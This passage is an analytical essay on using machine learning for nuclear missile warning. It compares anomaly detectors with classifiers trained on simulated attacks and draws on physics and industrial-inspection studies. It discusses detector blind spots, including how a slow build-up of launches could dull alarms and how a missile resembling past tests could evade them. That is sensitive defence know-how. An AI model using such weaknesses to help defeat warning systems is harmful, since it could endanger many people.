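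The opposite failure, a false alarm, happens when a network reconstructs normal data badly. Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) show in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* that a network with too little capacity does this because it keeps what all kinds of normal data share and loses what is specific to each. A network with too much freedom also reconstructs data that falls between the normal kinds. In their example, a network trained on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s can reconstruct a 1 so well that it fails to flag the 1 as abnormal.

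Kurtenbach, Manly and Metzinger (2025) nevertheless applied autoencoders to a related military problem in *Applying Deep Learning to Anomaly Detection of Russian Satellite Activity*. They trained several on five years of public orbital data to learn how Russian satellites normally behave, then looked for unusual activity before the invasion of Ukraine. Because they studied only one invasion and already knew when it had happened, their results cannot establish how reliably such anomalies would warn of another.

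**Forecasting models** predict the next reading from earlier ones and score the error. They suit warning data because a rocket's brightness and a region's launch count are both sequences. *A Comprehensive Forecasting-Based Framework for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025), which covers 58 datasets, found that the choice of forecaster matters more than the rule that turns errors into alarms. It measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only when a detector catches most anomalies and most of its alarms are real. F1 ranged from 0.344 to 0.688 across forecasters but only from 0.621 to 0.688 across alarm rules.

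A forecaster that adapts quickly to new readings can stop detecting an anomaly while it is still happening. In *Exploring Zero-Shot Foundation Models for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection*, Uray, Messineo and colleagues (2026) applied a large pre-trained forecaster to data from a water treatment plant without training it on the plant. The forecast error jumped when an anomaly began and again when it ended, but fell almost to zero in between because the model was then predicting from anomalous readings. A much simpler method, which fitted one fixed description of normal operation to the whole training set, reached an F1 of 0.833.

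Their forecaster used the previous 100 readings. A three-minute burn sampled every ten seconds gives only 18 readings, so a forecaster applied to individual tracks would have to rely on what it had learned from earlier launches.

### A comparison on reactor equipment

Argonne National Laboratory tested two of these families on real recordings from many sensors in a test loop, which circulates molten sodium like the cooling system of some reactors but has no nuclear core. For *A Comprehensive AI-Driven Cybersecurity Framework for Advanced Nuclear Reactor Control Systems*, Blakely, Li and colleagues (2025) altered the recordings to imitate 12 kinds of cyberattack at five levels of severity. They trained four methods on unaltered data only and ran 243 experiments.

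Change-point detection, which looks for abrupt shifts in individual sensors, had the highest mean AUROC, at 0.785. The mean was 0.636 for a forecasting network, 0.621 for a method that monitors relationships between sensors, and 0.580 for an autoencoder. The autoencoder's AUROC ranged from 0.091 to 0.920 depending on the attack. The team did not test a density model or a one-class boundary, so the results cannot be used to rank all four families. They show that a neural network may perform worse than simple statistical methods when an attack causes sudden changes.

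The loop usually runs steadily, so at first the neural networks learned mostly to reproduce constant readings, which made the attacks hard to tell from measurement noise. The team then trained them only on periods when many sensors were changing, discarding about 80 to 90% of the steady recordings. A missile-warning archive that is mostly quiet background could cause the same problem.

Attack data can also look too regular. One simulated attack rounded the sensor readings to fewer decimal places and added noise. This removed the small natural fluctuations that change-point detection relies on, so genuine data looked more suspicious than the attack and the AUROC fell below 0.5.

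### Do real launches count as normal?

With any family of algorithms, designers must decide whether to include the archive's real launches in the training data. This decision affects what the detector can find more than the choice of algorithm does.

If the model is trained to treat peacetime launches as normal, space launches and routine tests will raise few alarms, but a single attacking missile may also pass as a test. A launch from a silo field that had never fired a missile in peacetime would stand out by its position alone. A missile would be harder to distinguish from a test if it came from a known test site, or from waters where submarines hold exercises, and followed a heading used in earlier tests. Many such missiles would be anomalous only as a group (a collective anomaly), so the system would detect the attack only if it also scored groups of launches.

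If designers do not count launches as normal, they remove them from the data and train on the background alone. The system then treats any rocket as an anomaly, including a lone attacking missile that looks exactly like a test and any space launch that a schedule does not explain. Based on Hayes's figure of 6 to 20 missiles in an uneventful shift, it might raise about that many alarms per shift, and in wartime it could raise hundreds a day. Schedules would remove some of these alarms, but other countries do not announce every test, and nobody announces missile fire in a war. Blakely and colleagues had a similar problem at the sodium loop, where maintenance could look like an attack if nobody had flagged it.

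This second detector also produces much the same output for every rocket. It can flag a track as unlike cloud, fire or aircraft, but it has no basis for rating one launch as more worrying than another, because its training data included no launches.

Designers can split the job among three models, much as Strategic Command separates detection from discrimination. The first classifies each track as a rocket or not. It can be an ordinary classifier, because the archive holds thousands of real launches to train on. The second is an anomaly detector trained only on launches, and it scores how unusual each launch is given its site, heading and any matching notice. The third scores launches in groups.

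One drawback of dividing the job is that a missile the first model misses never reaches the others. If the first detects 95% of attacking missiles and the second flags 76% of those it receives, the two together flag 72%. Dividing the job also doesn't help detect a lone missile that matches past tests in every measured feature. The second model will not flag it, and the third will miss it because it looks for groups.

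### Counting launches

The simplest detector for groups of launches counts them. Suppose a region averages 0.2 launches a day, and the designers want to know how unlikely four or more would be in a given ten minutes. The usual starting point is the Poisson model, which assumes that events happen independently at a constant average rate. If λ is the average number of events in a period, the probability of exactly k events is λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!.

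Ten minutes is 1/144 of a day, so λ is 0.2/144, or about 0.0014. The probability of four or more launches in ten minutes is very close to λ⁴/24, or about 1.5 in 10 trillion. A year has 52,560 separate ten-minute periods, so one with four or more launches should occur about once in 120 million years. The system could raise an alarm as soon as it confirmed the fourth launch, without waiting for the ten minutes to end.

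The figure is misleading because launches are not independent. Armed forces fire missiles together in exercises and in wars. The Soviet Union fired four submarine-launched missiles in an exercise in March 1980, and Iran fired 200 missiles at Israel in October 2024.

Suppose the region still averages 0.2 launches a day, or 73 a year, but eight of them occur in two exercises that each launch four missiles within ten minutes. The chance of four launches in a given ten-minute period is now about 1 in 26,000. An alarm triggered by four launches in ten minutes would sound about twice a year, compared with once in 120 million years under the Poisson model.

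No archive could have confirmed the original figure of 1.5 in 10 trillion. Fifty years of recordings contain about 2.6 million ten-minute periods. If none of those periods contained four launches, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the true chance is below roughly 1 in 900,000. The original figure is much lower because it assumes independence.

War also changes the average launch rate. At 200 launches a day, even the Poisson model gives a 5% chance of four or more launches in ten minutes, so this would happen seven or eight times a day. The model's launch rate therefore has to depend on context, including whether a conventional war is under way.

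A better model would estimate how often salvos occur and how many missiles each contains. Under such a model, four launches are unusual but not nearly impossible, so a useful alarm would need either more launches or other evidence. The archive has little data on very large salvos. If its largest has 200 missiles, the probability the model assigns to a salvo of 400 depends mainly on the mathematical curve the designers chose for salvo sizes.

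The number of separate sites the missiles come from, whether silos and submarines fire at the same time, and whether the headings converge on one country may therefore be more informative than the size of the group. The sodium-loop experiments offer modest support for examining such relationships. The method that monitored relationships between sensors averaged only 0.621 overall but reached 0.810 on coordinated attacks against several sites, the only type of attack on which it outperformed the other three methods.

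### Contaminated data and a moving baseline

Training on peacetime data works only if the recordings contain what the designers think they contain. The archive contains no nuclear attacks, but it may contain data from faulty sensors, mislabelled events and, for a detector meant to train on background alone, launches that nobody removed. Bouman and Heskes cite several studies in which autoencoders readily learned to reconstruct anomalies left in their training data.

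A small amount of contamination can matter if it is concentrated. Suppose 1 in 1,000 training tracks is a launch included by mistake, and these launches are so similar that they occupy 1/10,000 of the range of possible measurements. The density there is at least ten times what it would be if all the tracks were spread evenly, so a density model may well rate the next launch as normal. Scattered contamination does less harm. Li and colleagues trained on tables in which 0.8% to 10% of the rows were anomalies and still found most of the anomalies in many tables, but they had shifted each row at random, so the anomalies formed no cluster.

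Hayes quotes rules that require regional warning units to cancel a false report immediately and to explain in a daily report why they assigned an event to the wrong type. Designers could use these cancellations and explanations to correct labels in the archive before training.

Even a clean archive goes out of date as new satellites with different sensitivity enter service, commercial companies launch more rockets, and wars begin and end. Without updates, a model will raise more and more alarms over activity that has become routine. *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) treats separating true anomalies from such shifts in normal behaviour as a main challenge for detectors built on large pre-trained models.

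Regular updating creates the opposite danger, because a slow build-up can become part of the model's baseline. Suppose a region starts with six launches a month and the number grows by 10% every month. One detector compares each month with the average of the previous three and raises an alarm at three standard deviations above it, using the Poisson model. After two years the region has 59 launches a month, but the average of the previous three months is 49, so the latest count is only about 1.4 standard deviations above average. Leaving random variation aside, this detector raises no alarm until the region reaches about 255 launches a month, more than three years after the build-up began. A second detector, which keeps the original average of six, raises an alarm in the ninth month.

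The build-up also weakens the alarm for salvos. If the designers use the new average in the Poisson model, the calculated chance of four launches in ten minutes rises with the fourth power of the rate, to about 9,400 times its original value. An adversary could in principle raise its launch rate on purpose to weaken the alarm, although an ordinary expansion of testing would have the same effect.

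Uray and colleagues saw the same thing happen at the water plant, where the adaptive forecaster began treating an anomaly as normal within minutes, while a fixed model would have kept flagging it. Designers could therefore run a frozen model alongside the updated one and have analysts investigate when the two diverge. The analysts would still have to decide whether the change was harmless. Each new baseline they approved would replace the old one in the frozen model, so someone would have to keep earlier versions running too to preserve the older baselines.

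## Learning to recognise an attack from simulated examples

The designers of an attack classifier have to decide what it should recognise before they simulate any attacks, because people who discuss machine learning in missile warning often treat three different tasks as one.

### A missile-like signal, a type of missile or an attack

The simplest task is to recognise a missile-like signal, a small hot spot that behaves like a rocket and not like a fire or a sunlit cloud. The military could train a classifier for this largely on the real launches in its archive. Outside researchers have no access to those recordings, so they simulate them. Stumpp, Byrne and George (2023), in *Point-Source Target Detection and Localization in Single-Frame Infrared Imagery*, trained ten neural networks on simulated satellite images that each contained one target. Nine of the networks trained successfully and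 detected 82% to 84% of the targets. These networks found nearly every target whose peak was more than ten times the local variation in the background, but detection fell steeply below five times. Replacing one network with another raised detection from 82.3% to 84.3% but increased false detections from 28 to 120 per thousand images. The test images came from the same simulator as the training images, so these figures may not hold for a real sensor.

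Recognising a missile's type means, for example, distinguishing a submarine-launched missile from a land-based one by its brightness, acceleration and staging. Test launches provide real, labelled examples of every type the satellites have observed, and simulation can provide examples of the others. A missile's type gives little indication of its purpose. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (2026), which covers airborne objects more generally, infers a target's type from measurements such as speed, acceleration, altitude and radar reflection, and treats its intent as a separate problem.

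Recognising an attack means judging where the missiles are heading, how many there are and what else is happening. Every positive example for this task is simulated.

*ChatNC3* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reports a public debate in Washington in January 2025 that shows how the tasks get mixed up. Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official, argued that computers should help classify missiles and work out their flight paths if they can do it faster. Paul Scharre, who led the working group behind the Pentagon's policies on autonomous weapons, replied, "What is the training data set we have for nuclear war?" His objection is decisive against learning to recognise an attack from real examples, but it is much weaker against Mineiro's proposals, because real launches provide data for both classifying missiles and working out their flight paths.

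### Building the training set

Designers of an attack classifier start with a list of scenarios, which might include a large salvo from silo fields, a few submarine-launched missiles on short flights, a single missile, and a nuclear strike in the middle of a conventional war. Within each scenario, simulation software varies the number of missiles, the launch sites, the timing, the headings, the weather and which satellites are working.

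Designers also choose what share of the simulated examples each scenario gets. The simulated density h2 is an average of the scenarios' densities, weighted by those shares. If submarine attacks make up 1% of the simulated examples, then for a track that only a submarine attack would produce, the classifier's odds of an attack are a hundredth of what they would be if all the simulated examples were submarine attacks.

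The next step is to simulate what the sensors would record. A physics-based program such as ASSET, which the US Air Force Institute of Technology developed, models the scene, the atmosphere and the sensor's own noise. *Unresolved Object Detection Using Synthetic Data Generation and Artificial Neural Networks* (Sinn, 2019) used ASSET to train some early networks for this purpose.

The designers then insert the simulated missiles into real peacetime recordings. For example, they might add a simulated salvo to a ten-minute recording from a winter night that contains real fires, aircraft and sensor faults. This way, they don't have to simulate the background, which is messier than most models of it.

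Gravitational-wave astronomers have built many classifiers this way. They look for faint ripples in space from merging black holes or neutron stars, using detectors that also pick up a lot of local noise. Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *AI-enabled gravitational-waves searches for binary neutron stars at optimal sensitivity*, describe the training of Aframe, a neural network that searches data from two American detectors. They calculate signals from general relativity and add them to real detector noise. They also add some signals to only one detector, or swap the two detectors' versions of a signal, and label these examples as noise. The network therefore has to learn that a real signal appears consistently in both detectors, because it would misclassify these examples if it treated any trace of a simulated signal as real.

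Missile-warning designers need a similar safeguard. If every simulated track in the training set belongs to an attack, a classifier can score well by spotting a quirk of the simulator, such as brightness curves that are slightly too smooth, and it would then fail on a real attack. Adding simulated test launches and space launches to the peacetime class removes that shortcut. Designers can also simulate launches that really happened and train a separate classifier to tell the simulated versions from the recordings. An AUROC near 0.5 would mean the classifier found no difference, which would be good evidence that the simulated missiles are realistic, though not that the attack scenarios are.

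### Training and correcting for rarity

Training adjusts the model to reduce its *cross-entropy loss*. If p is the model's output for an example, the loss is −ln(p) when the example is a simulated attack and −ln(1 − p) when it comes from peacetime. For a simulated attack, the loss is 0.11 if the output is 0.9 and 4.6 if the output is 0.01, so confident mistakes are heavily penalised. If 1,000 training examples have almost identical features and 750 of them are simulated attacks, the output with the lowest average loss for this group is 0.75, the share of attacks in it. The output of a well-trained model can therefore serve as a probability, but only where attacks are as common as they are in the training set.

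Designers often use equal numbers of positives and negatives, and attacks are far rarer than that. The correction is

real odds of an attack = classifier's odds × (real prior odds ÷ training prior odds),

where the prior odds are the odds before anyone looks at the track. Suppose a classifier from a balanced training set gives a track a score of 0.999. Its odds are 999 to 1 and the training prior odds are 1. If one track in ten million really belongs to an attack, the corrected odds are 999 × 1/10,000,000, or about 0.0001. A score that looks like near-certainty amounts to a probability of about one in ten thousand.

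A track would need a score of 0.9999999 to have an even chance of being an attack. If such scores were accurate, no more than one peacetime track in ten million could score that high. Checking this with 95% confidence would require about 30 million peacetime tracks, with none reaching that score.

The prior of one in ten million is only an illustration, and designers cannot get the true figure from any archive. The prior would also change with events: if a crisis made an attack a hundred times more likely, the same score of 0.999 would mean a probability of about 1%. Tracks are also not independent, because one attacking missile makes it much more likely that the next track is another. Designers can account for this by applying the prior to a period, such as ten minutes, and having the classifier score everything in that period together.

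With a single prior for all tracks, the correction changes the number people see but not the classifier's ranking of the tracks. Designers can therefore still set the threshold from held-out peacetime data. Gupta and colleagues created ten years of artificial background by shifting one detector's recordings in time relative to the other's. The shift was longer than a gravitational wave takes to travel between the detectors, so no real signal could line up in both and anything the network flagged was a false alarm. They also doubled the false-alarm rates they reported, because Aframe runs a separate search for black holes that also raises false alarms. A warning system with several classifiers would likewise have to count the false alarms from all of them.

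Shifting satellite data against radar data would be less useful for missile warning because it would separate the infrared and radar records of every test launch. Those launches are the harmless events that a classifier is most likely to mistake for an attack.

### Tracks that fit no class

A classifier with fixed classes divides 100% of its confidence among them, whatever the input. Many networks first compute a raw score for each class and then convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Suppose a track unlike anything in the training data gets low raw scores for all three of a model's classes (−6 for fire, −5 for test launch and −2 for attack). The softmax function turns these into 1.7%, 4.7% and 93.6%. It uses only the differences between the scores, so the probabilities don't show that all three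 scores were low. If the fire and attack scores had been swapped, the model would have been equally confident that the track was a fire.

*Open-set recognition* lets a classifier label a track "unknown". It could do so whenever the highest class probability is low, but that test would miss the track in this example, whose highest probability is 94%. A better method also rejects a track that lies too far from the training examples of its most probable class. This distance test is a form of anomaly detection, so it depends on the choice of features and scales. Designers must also decide how the system handles unknown tracks, because it will miss novel attacks if it ignores them and raise false alarms for unfamiliar but harmless events if it raises an alarm for each one.

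### Type, origin and likely target

Unlike an anomaly detector, an attack classifier can report a missile's type, launch point and probable target, because it trains on simulated examples labelled with all three. While the engines are burning, the missile could still come down anywhere in a large area, so the target estimate starts out broad and narrows as the burn nears its end.

Training on such details may also improve detection. In *Identifying and Mitigating Machine Learning Biases for the Gravitational Wave Detection Problem*, Nagarajan and Messenger (2025) trained networks both to decide whether a signal was present and to estimate the time of a merger and a measure of the objects' masses. When they removed the two estimates from one network's training, it detected fewer signals.

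Conventional tracking software can calculate a launch point and a possible impact area too, whichever kind of model raised the alarm. The classifier mainly adds the missile's type and the scenario the launches most resemble.

### Evidence from gravitational-wave astronomy

Searches for gravitational waves usually compare the data with a large bank of precomputed signals, called templates. *MLGWSC-1* (Schäfer, Zelenka and colleagues, 2022) reports a contest between this method and others, including four machine-learning systems. The contestants searched month-long datasets into which the organisers had inserted simulated black-hole mergers. The organisers measured each system's sensitive distance, roughly how far away it can detect a merger. At one false alarm a month, the best machine-learning systems reached up to 95% of the template search's distance in simulated noise, but at most about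 70% in real noise. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so 70% of the distance covers only about a third of the volume. Testing a missile classifier against simulated clouds and fires could similarly overstate how well it would perform against real ones.

Later systems did better. *Deep Residual Networks for Gravitational Wave Detection* (Nousi, Koloniari and colleagues, 2022) presented AresGW, a network that exceeded the template search's sensitive distance "in a specific setting". *New Gravitational Wave Discoveries Enabled by Machine Learning* (2024) reported that an improved version found eight new candidate events within the range of masses it had trained on. Aframe went into live use during the detectors' fourth observing run and contributed to 23 public alerts for black-hole mergers, all of which template searches also detected. Gupta and colleagues have since extended Aframe to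 neutron stars. Its sensitivity there is comparable to that of template searches, but somewhat lower for the lightest pairs at the strictest thresholds.

Nagarajan and Messenger argue that a greater sensitive distance does not necessarily mean a better detector. They compared systems on the contest's real-noise data, which contained about 96,000 inserted signals, most of them too faint for any method to find. The table gives results at one false alarm a month, including those for two versions of their own network, Sage. A megaparsec is about 3.3 million light years.

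| System | Sensitive distance (megaparsecs) | Signals detected |
|---|---|---|
| Template search | 1,539 | 3,857 |
| AresGW | 1,574 | 2,893 |
| Sage, narrower noise training | 1,553 | 3,306 |
| Sage, broader noise training | 1,638 | 4,290 |

AresGW scored slightly higher than the template search on the distance measure but found 25% fewer signals. The distance formula gives extra weight to heavy black holes, which AresGW detected well. It was much weaker on lighter pairs, whose signals last longer than the one-second windows it examined. Similarly, a classifier's average detection rate for missile attacks could be high because of excellent results on large salvos, even if it almost never detected another scenario. Designers should therefore report results for each scenario separately.

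The broader version of Sage found 11% more signals than the template search, but this result also calls for caution because Nagarajan and Messenger trained it with noise spectra from the same month they tested it on, though not with that month's noise recordings. They also chose among saved copies of the network by how many test signals each one found. The narrower version, which did not use that month's spectra, found 14% fewer signals than the template search. Missile-warning designers could not train with background data from a future attack.

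*Robustness of Sensitivity Evaluations for Gravitational Wave Detection Algorithms* (Koloniari, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025), by members of the AresGW team, challenged the use of detection counts. They inserted the same signals into ten different samples of real noise. At one false alarm a month, AresGW detected between 1,668 and 3,470 of the signals, while its sensitive distance varied only from 1,459 to 1,575 megaparsecs. They also found that the contest's noise data still contained real gravitational waves. Removing the known ones raised the average count in one set of tests from 2,913 to 3,471.

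A few leftover signals can matter that much because the threshold for one false alarm a month depends on the highest scores in a month of background. A real signal among those scores counts as a false alarm and raises the threshold. One overlooked missile launch in recordings assumed to be empty could raise a missile classifier's threshold in the same way. The two teams' criticisms are compatible because sensitive distance can hide a blind spot and a count from a single month can be very inaccurate.

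Nagarajan and Messenger list eleven biases that can distort a classifier's training or testing, and several could easily arise in missile warning. One arises when examples are spread evenly across one property but unevenly across another that matters. If designers draw the masses of two black holes evenly from 7 to 50 times the Sun's, only 0.22% of the resulting signals last longer than eight seconds, although the longest last about eleven, so the network has few long signals to learn from. Drawing missile ranges evenly could likewise produce very few examples of some flight times or burn durations. Another bias comes from too little variety. When Nagarajan and Messenger restricted training to a fixed set of a million signals and a million noise samples from three weeks of recordings, Sage detected far fewer signals, even after they readjusted its settings.

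Astronomers who search for gravitational waves have a great advantage over the designers of an attack classifier, because general relativity predicts the shape of a merger's signal and detectors have recorded hundreds of real mergers to check it against. The designers can use physics to predict how a given missile will fly, but not how a government will attack.

### When the intelligence is wrong

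Simulations of an adversary's missiles depend on what intelligence agencies know about them. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu et al., 2023) argues that this makes a learned warning system unreliable, because errors in the intelligence will bias the training data and there may be too few real events to reveal them. In the paper's example, a model fitted too closely to known Russian and Chinese missiles might misclassify sensor data from a new North Korean one.

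Their argument rests partly on missile launches being infrequent, but launches are not rare in the records of American satellites. North Korea also tests many of its missiles, and each test gives the satellites a real example. The argument is stronger for a missile that has never flown before the day of an attack, and stronger still for the attack itself. The harm from a misclassification depends on the task. A system might put a new missile in the wrong class and still recognise it as a rocket heading for North America. The danger is greatest if the attack classifier depends on the missile's type being identified correctly.

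Instead of trusting a single intelligence estimate, designers can simulate missiles with a wide range of burn times, brightnesses and accelerations, including combinations that no known missile has. In the earlier example with one feature, the brightness measure z, a classifier trained on attacks with a mean of +4 and a standard deviation of 1 detected practically none of the attacks centred on −4. If the designers are less sure of their estimate and use a standard deviation of 3, about 9% of the simulated attacks are dimmer than the median peacetime track. At the same false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, the best test then raises an alarm when z is above 3.10 or below −4.10. It still detects 82% of the attacks centred on +4, and it also detects 46% of those centred on −4.

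Widening one feature barely lowers the classifier's detection rate, but widening many lowers it substantially. If designers widened all 20 features in the earlier example, the rate would fall from 82% towards the anomaly detector's 17.5%. They therefore have to choose which features to widen, and that choice again depends on judgements about the adversary.

Simulating a wide range of possibilities works better for missiles than for attack plans. Physical limits on thrust, fuel and acceleration allow designers to cover most feasible missiles without knowing much about any one country's. No comparable limits apply to how many missiles an attacker fires first, the order in which it fires them or the pretext it uses to disguise them, so even a very broad set of scenarios can leave out the plan an adversary chooses.

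## Detecting attacks unlike those in the training data

An attack classifier trains only on attacks its designers thought of, so its value in a real attack depends on how well it detects the ones they left out. There seems to be no published test of this on missile-warning data. The closest experiments come from particle physics, where researchers also search for signals that nobody has recorded and that theory predicts only loosely. In factory inspection and image recognition, real anomalies are available, so researchers can measure the errors caused by training a model on simulated or incomplete examples.

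### One simulated signal

In 2011 physicists were still looking for the Higgs boson, a particle whose mass they did not know, so anyone who trained a classifier on simulated Higgs collisions had to assume a mass. *Semi-supervised anomaly detection* (Kuusela, Vatanen and colleagues, 2011) tested what happens when the assumed mass is wrong.

They took simulated collisions at the Tevatron, an American accelerator, and compressed eight measurements of each collision into two numbers. Their anomaly method first fitted a mixture of five bell-shaped clusters to 3,406 ordinary collisions. For the test, they added 400 Higgs collisions to another 3,406 ordinary ones and fitted this formula to the whole sample:

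p(x) = (1 − λ) × p_ordinary(x) + λ × p_extra(x)

The ordinary part stayed fixed, so the extra clusters could account only for collisions it left unexplained. The fitted value of λ is an estimate of the share of Higgs collisions in the sample. The researchers repeated the test for Higgs masses of 100, 115, 135 and 150 GeV, the unit physicists use for particle masses.

A neural network trained for comparison on collisions with a Higgs mass of 150 GeV did about as well as the anomaly method at that mass but worse at others. The researchers judged that it would probably miss a Higgs boson of 100 GeV. The anomaly method found the signal with fairly constant accuracy at all four masses, and it estimated the share of Higgs collisions at 10.0% to 12.2%, close to the true 10.5%. It was still weakest at 100 GeV, where the excess was 1.8 standard deviations, compared with 3.3 at 150 GeV, because the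 lighter signal lay among more of the ordinary collisions.

The experiment favored the anomaly method. The team used 5 to 50 times more signal than a real sample would contain because they had too few ordinary collisions to find a weaker signal. The method also worked well only with up to about three features. And the network trained on a single mass was a weak baseline, since physicists could have trained it on all four masses.

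The method needs many events at once, which is a bigger difficulty for missile warning. Unlike the anomaly detectors described so far, it learns part of its model from the data it is examining, and those data must contain enough signal events to form a cluster. It could not score the first track of an attack. It might help with a large salvo, but only after many missiles had appeared.

### Simulated defects and real ones

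Kuusela and colleagues trained and tested on simulated Higgs collisions, so differences between simulated and real collisions could not affect their results. An attack classifier could perform worse in use if real attacks differ from the simulated ones. Researchers can measure this effect in factory inspection, where real defects are available for comparison.

In *Effectiveness of Synthetic Defects for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Small Load Carriers*, Wahyudi, Paxton and colleagues (2026) studied photographs of reusable containers that factories use for transport, 1,929 of intact containers and 1,156 of defective ones. They made artificial defects by blending patches shaped by random noise patterns into the images of intact containers.

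A classifier trained on intact carriers and these artificial defects reached an AUROC of only 0.65 on real defects. Placing the patches mainly on the carrier and matching their size to that of real defects raised the AUROC to 0.70. Adding 5% of the real defects to the training data raised it to 0.81, and adding 10% raised it to 0.88.

Three anomaly-detection methods reached 0.87 to 0.90 without any real defects. They also train on artificial defects with the same kind of noise, but use them as a contrast to learn what intact carriers look like. Wahyudi and colleagues concluded that for this purpose the defects apparently only need to differ from intact samples. Steinwart and colleagues used evenly scattered points in the same way to train an anomaly detector.

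The classifier was a simple linear one on top of a fixed image network, while the anomaly methods were more elaborate. This difference cannot be the main reason for the gap, because the same classifier reached 0.88 when trained with some real defects. The quality of the examples mattered more than the design of the model. The tailored recipe, which the team considered more realistic, did not help the anomaly methods. Two of them did no better than before, and the third fell to 0.42 because the patches were too small for it.

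To explain the classifier's poor results, Wahyudi and colleagues compared the directions in which real and artificial defects change an image's features. They subtracted the average features of intact carriers from those of defective carriers, which gives an arrow, d_real. A second arrow, d_syn, is the average change that an artificial defect makes to an intact image. The angle θ between the arrows follows from

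cos θ = (d_syn · d_real) / (‖d_syn‖ × ‖d_real‖).

An angle of 0° means artificial and real defects change the features in the same direction, and 90° means the changes are unrelated. The team made the same measurements on MVTec AD, a standard benchmark of industrial images. The last column of the table gives the angle between two halves of the real defects, which shows how much of the angle between artificial and real defects could come from chance and variety among the defects.

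| Images | AUROC, artificial defects only | AUROC with 10% of real defects | Angle, artificial to real | Angle, real to real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark textures | 0.995 | 0.994 | 42° | 15° |
| Benchmark objects | 0.87 | 0.89 | 65° | 37° |
| Carriers | 0.70 | 0.88 | 73° | 23° |

On the benchmark textures, training on artificial defects worked as well as training on real ones, so someone who had tested the classifier only there would have expected it to work on the carriers. The lack of real defects in training hurt the classifier most on the carriers, where the angle for artificial defects exceeded the angle for real ones by 50°, compared with 27° and 28° on the benchmark. That fits the team's explanation, but three groups of images are too few to establish it.

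The angle can also be used to estimate when training on a wrong simulation becomes worse than using no simulation. In the example with 20 independent features, an attack lies 4 standard deviations from normal and one harmless track in a thousand raises an alarm. If the real attack lies at an angle θ to the simulated one, a classifier that measures only the simulated direction sees a shift of 4 × cos θ. It detects 82% of attacks at 0°, 45% at 42°, 8% at 65° and 3% at 73°. The anomaly detector detects 17.5% at any angle, so the classifier is better up to about 57°. With fewer features, the anomaly detector does better and overtakes the classifier at a smaller angle. With 100 features, the classifier is better up to a little over 70°.

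Designers could measure this angle for test launches by simulating launches that the satellites have recorded and comparing the two arrows, but nobody can measure it for a nuclear attack.

### Training on many kinds of signal

Designers can train a classifier on a broad range of simulated attacks instead of just one. *Anomaly Detection for Physics Analysis and Less than Supervised Learning* (Nachman, 2020) describes an early attempt at a similar approach in particle physics. Physicists trained a classifier on artificial signal collisions that had no preferred mass or energy and covered every arrangement of a given number of particles. The classifier could learn general features, such as how many separate cores a spray of particles has. It was less sensitive to any particular signal than a search designed for that signal, but could be more sensitive to signals that nobody had targeted.

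Caron, Ruiz de Austri and Zhang (2022), in *Mixture-of-theories Training*, instead combined the signals that existing theories predict. They simulated 116 signals of 31 types from different theories, using 10,000 collisions from each so that no theory had extra weight. They were initially unsure this would work, because such a wide range might have left the classifier insensitive to each individual signal.

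The mixed classifiers generally did much better than classifiers trained on one signal when tested on a different signal. For two of the four types of collision, performance stopped improving after about ten signals. Training the single-signal classifiers on more collisions of the same kind did not bring them up to the level of the mixed ones, so the benefit came from the variety of signals. This suggests that an attack classifier would gain more from a second simulated scenario than from a hundredth variation on the first.

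They then compared the mixed classifiers with anomaly detectors from an earlier contest. They scored each method by dividing the share of signal it keeps by the square root of the share of ordinary collisions it keeps. A method that keeps 30% of the signal and 0.01% of the ordinary collisions scores 0.3/√0.0001, or 30. On the contest's open data, the mixed classifiers scored higher on the median signal and on the hardest one, while some anomaly detectors had a higher best score.

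Caron and colleagues attribute part of this success to training signals that resembled those in the open data. A second dataset was a stricter test because the team did not know which signals it contained, and another researcher held the answers and did the scoring. On this dataset, the best anomaly detectors beat every classifier, and the mixed classifiers beat the rest. Of the anomaly detectors, only those that had done best earlier were tested. The result is therefore good evidence that a well-chosen anomaly detector can outperform classifiers, but designers would have to know which one to choose.

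Two physics studies from 2026 went further by removing whole groups of signals from training. Li, Nachman and Noll (2026), in *Signal-Aware Contrastive Latent Spaces for Anomaly Detection*, trained a network to reduce each collision to six numbers, placing collisions from the same process close together and those from different processes far apart. They trained one version on ordinary collisions and eight families of simulated signal, a second with one mass left out of a family, a third with an entire family left out, and a fourth on ordinary collisions alone. They then used each version in the same search for differences between the data and an estimate of the ordinary collisions.

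A network trained on a heavy particle at masses of 200, 300 and 500 GeV detected it at 400 GeV nearly as well as one also trained at 400 GeV. The version trained on ordinary collisions alone failed to find this signal. Leaving out an entire family of signals reduced performance more, but the search could still detect most signals at lower strengths than the version trained on ordinary collisions. For three signals, neither version reached the target of three standard deviations at any strength tested, and for one of them even training with nothing left out fell short.

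A few months later, a larger team that included the same three physicists tested the idea again in *Towards anomaly detection searches for new physics signatures including Higgs bosons* (Cheng, Gonski and colleagues, 2026). They compared a network trained with simulated signals ("semi-supervised") with one trained only on ordinary collisions ("unsupervised"). The semi-supervised network almost always did best across 12 signal models. The unsupervised network learned to compress and reconstruct collisions. It tended to discard rare features, such as the presence of an electron, because they contributed little to its reconstruction error, even though they distinguished some of the signals.

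That comparison overstates what the simulated signals contributed, because the semi-supervised network was also about 27 times as large and received more detailed inputs. Li, Nachman and Noll used the same type of network throughout, so differences in network design affect their comparison less.

Cheng and colleagues also removed an entire family of signals from the semi-supervised network's training. For the signal they tested, the lowest production rate that the search could rule out rose from 1.47 to 3.24 femtobarns, making the search about 2.2 times less sensitive. It was still more sensitive than the best simple rule, a threshold on one measurement, which could rule out rates down to 4.34 femtobarns. Although this result covers only one signal, it agrees with the earlier study that knowledge of other signals helped with an unfamiliar one, but less than knowledge of that signal itself.

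These results are the strongest argument for simulation, and they partly apply to missile warning. Leaving out one mass is like simulating missiles that burn for 150 and 200 seconds and then encountering one that burns for 175, which a classifier trained on a wide range of missiles should handle. Leaving out a family is more like encountering an attack plan that no one simulated. But two attack plans might share nothing except the use of missiles, while the physicists' families have much in common, because all of them obey the same conservation laws and the 2026 studies looked only at signals containing a Higgs boson.

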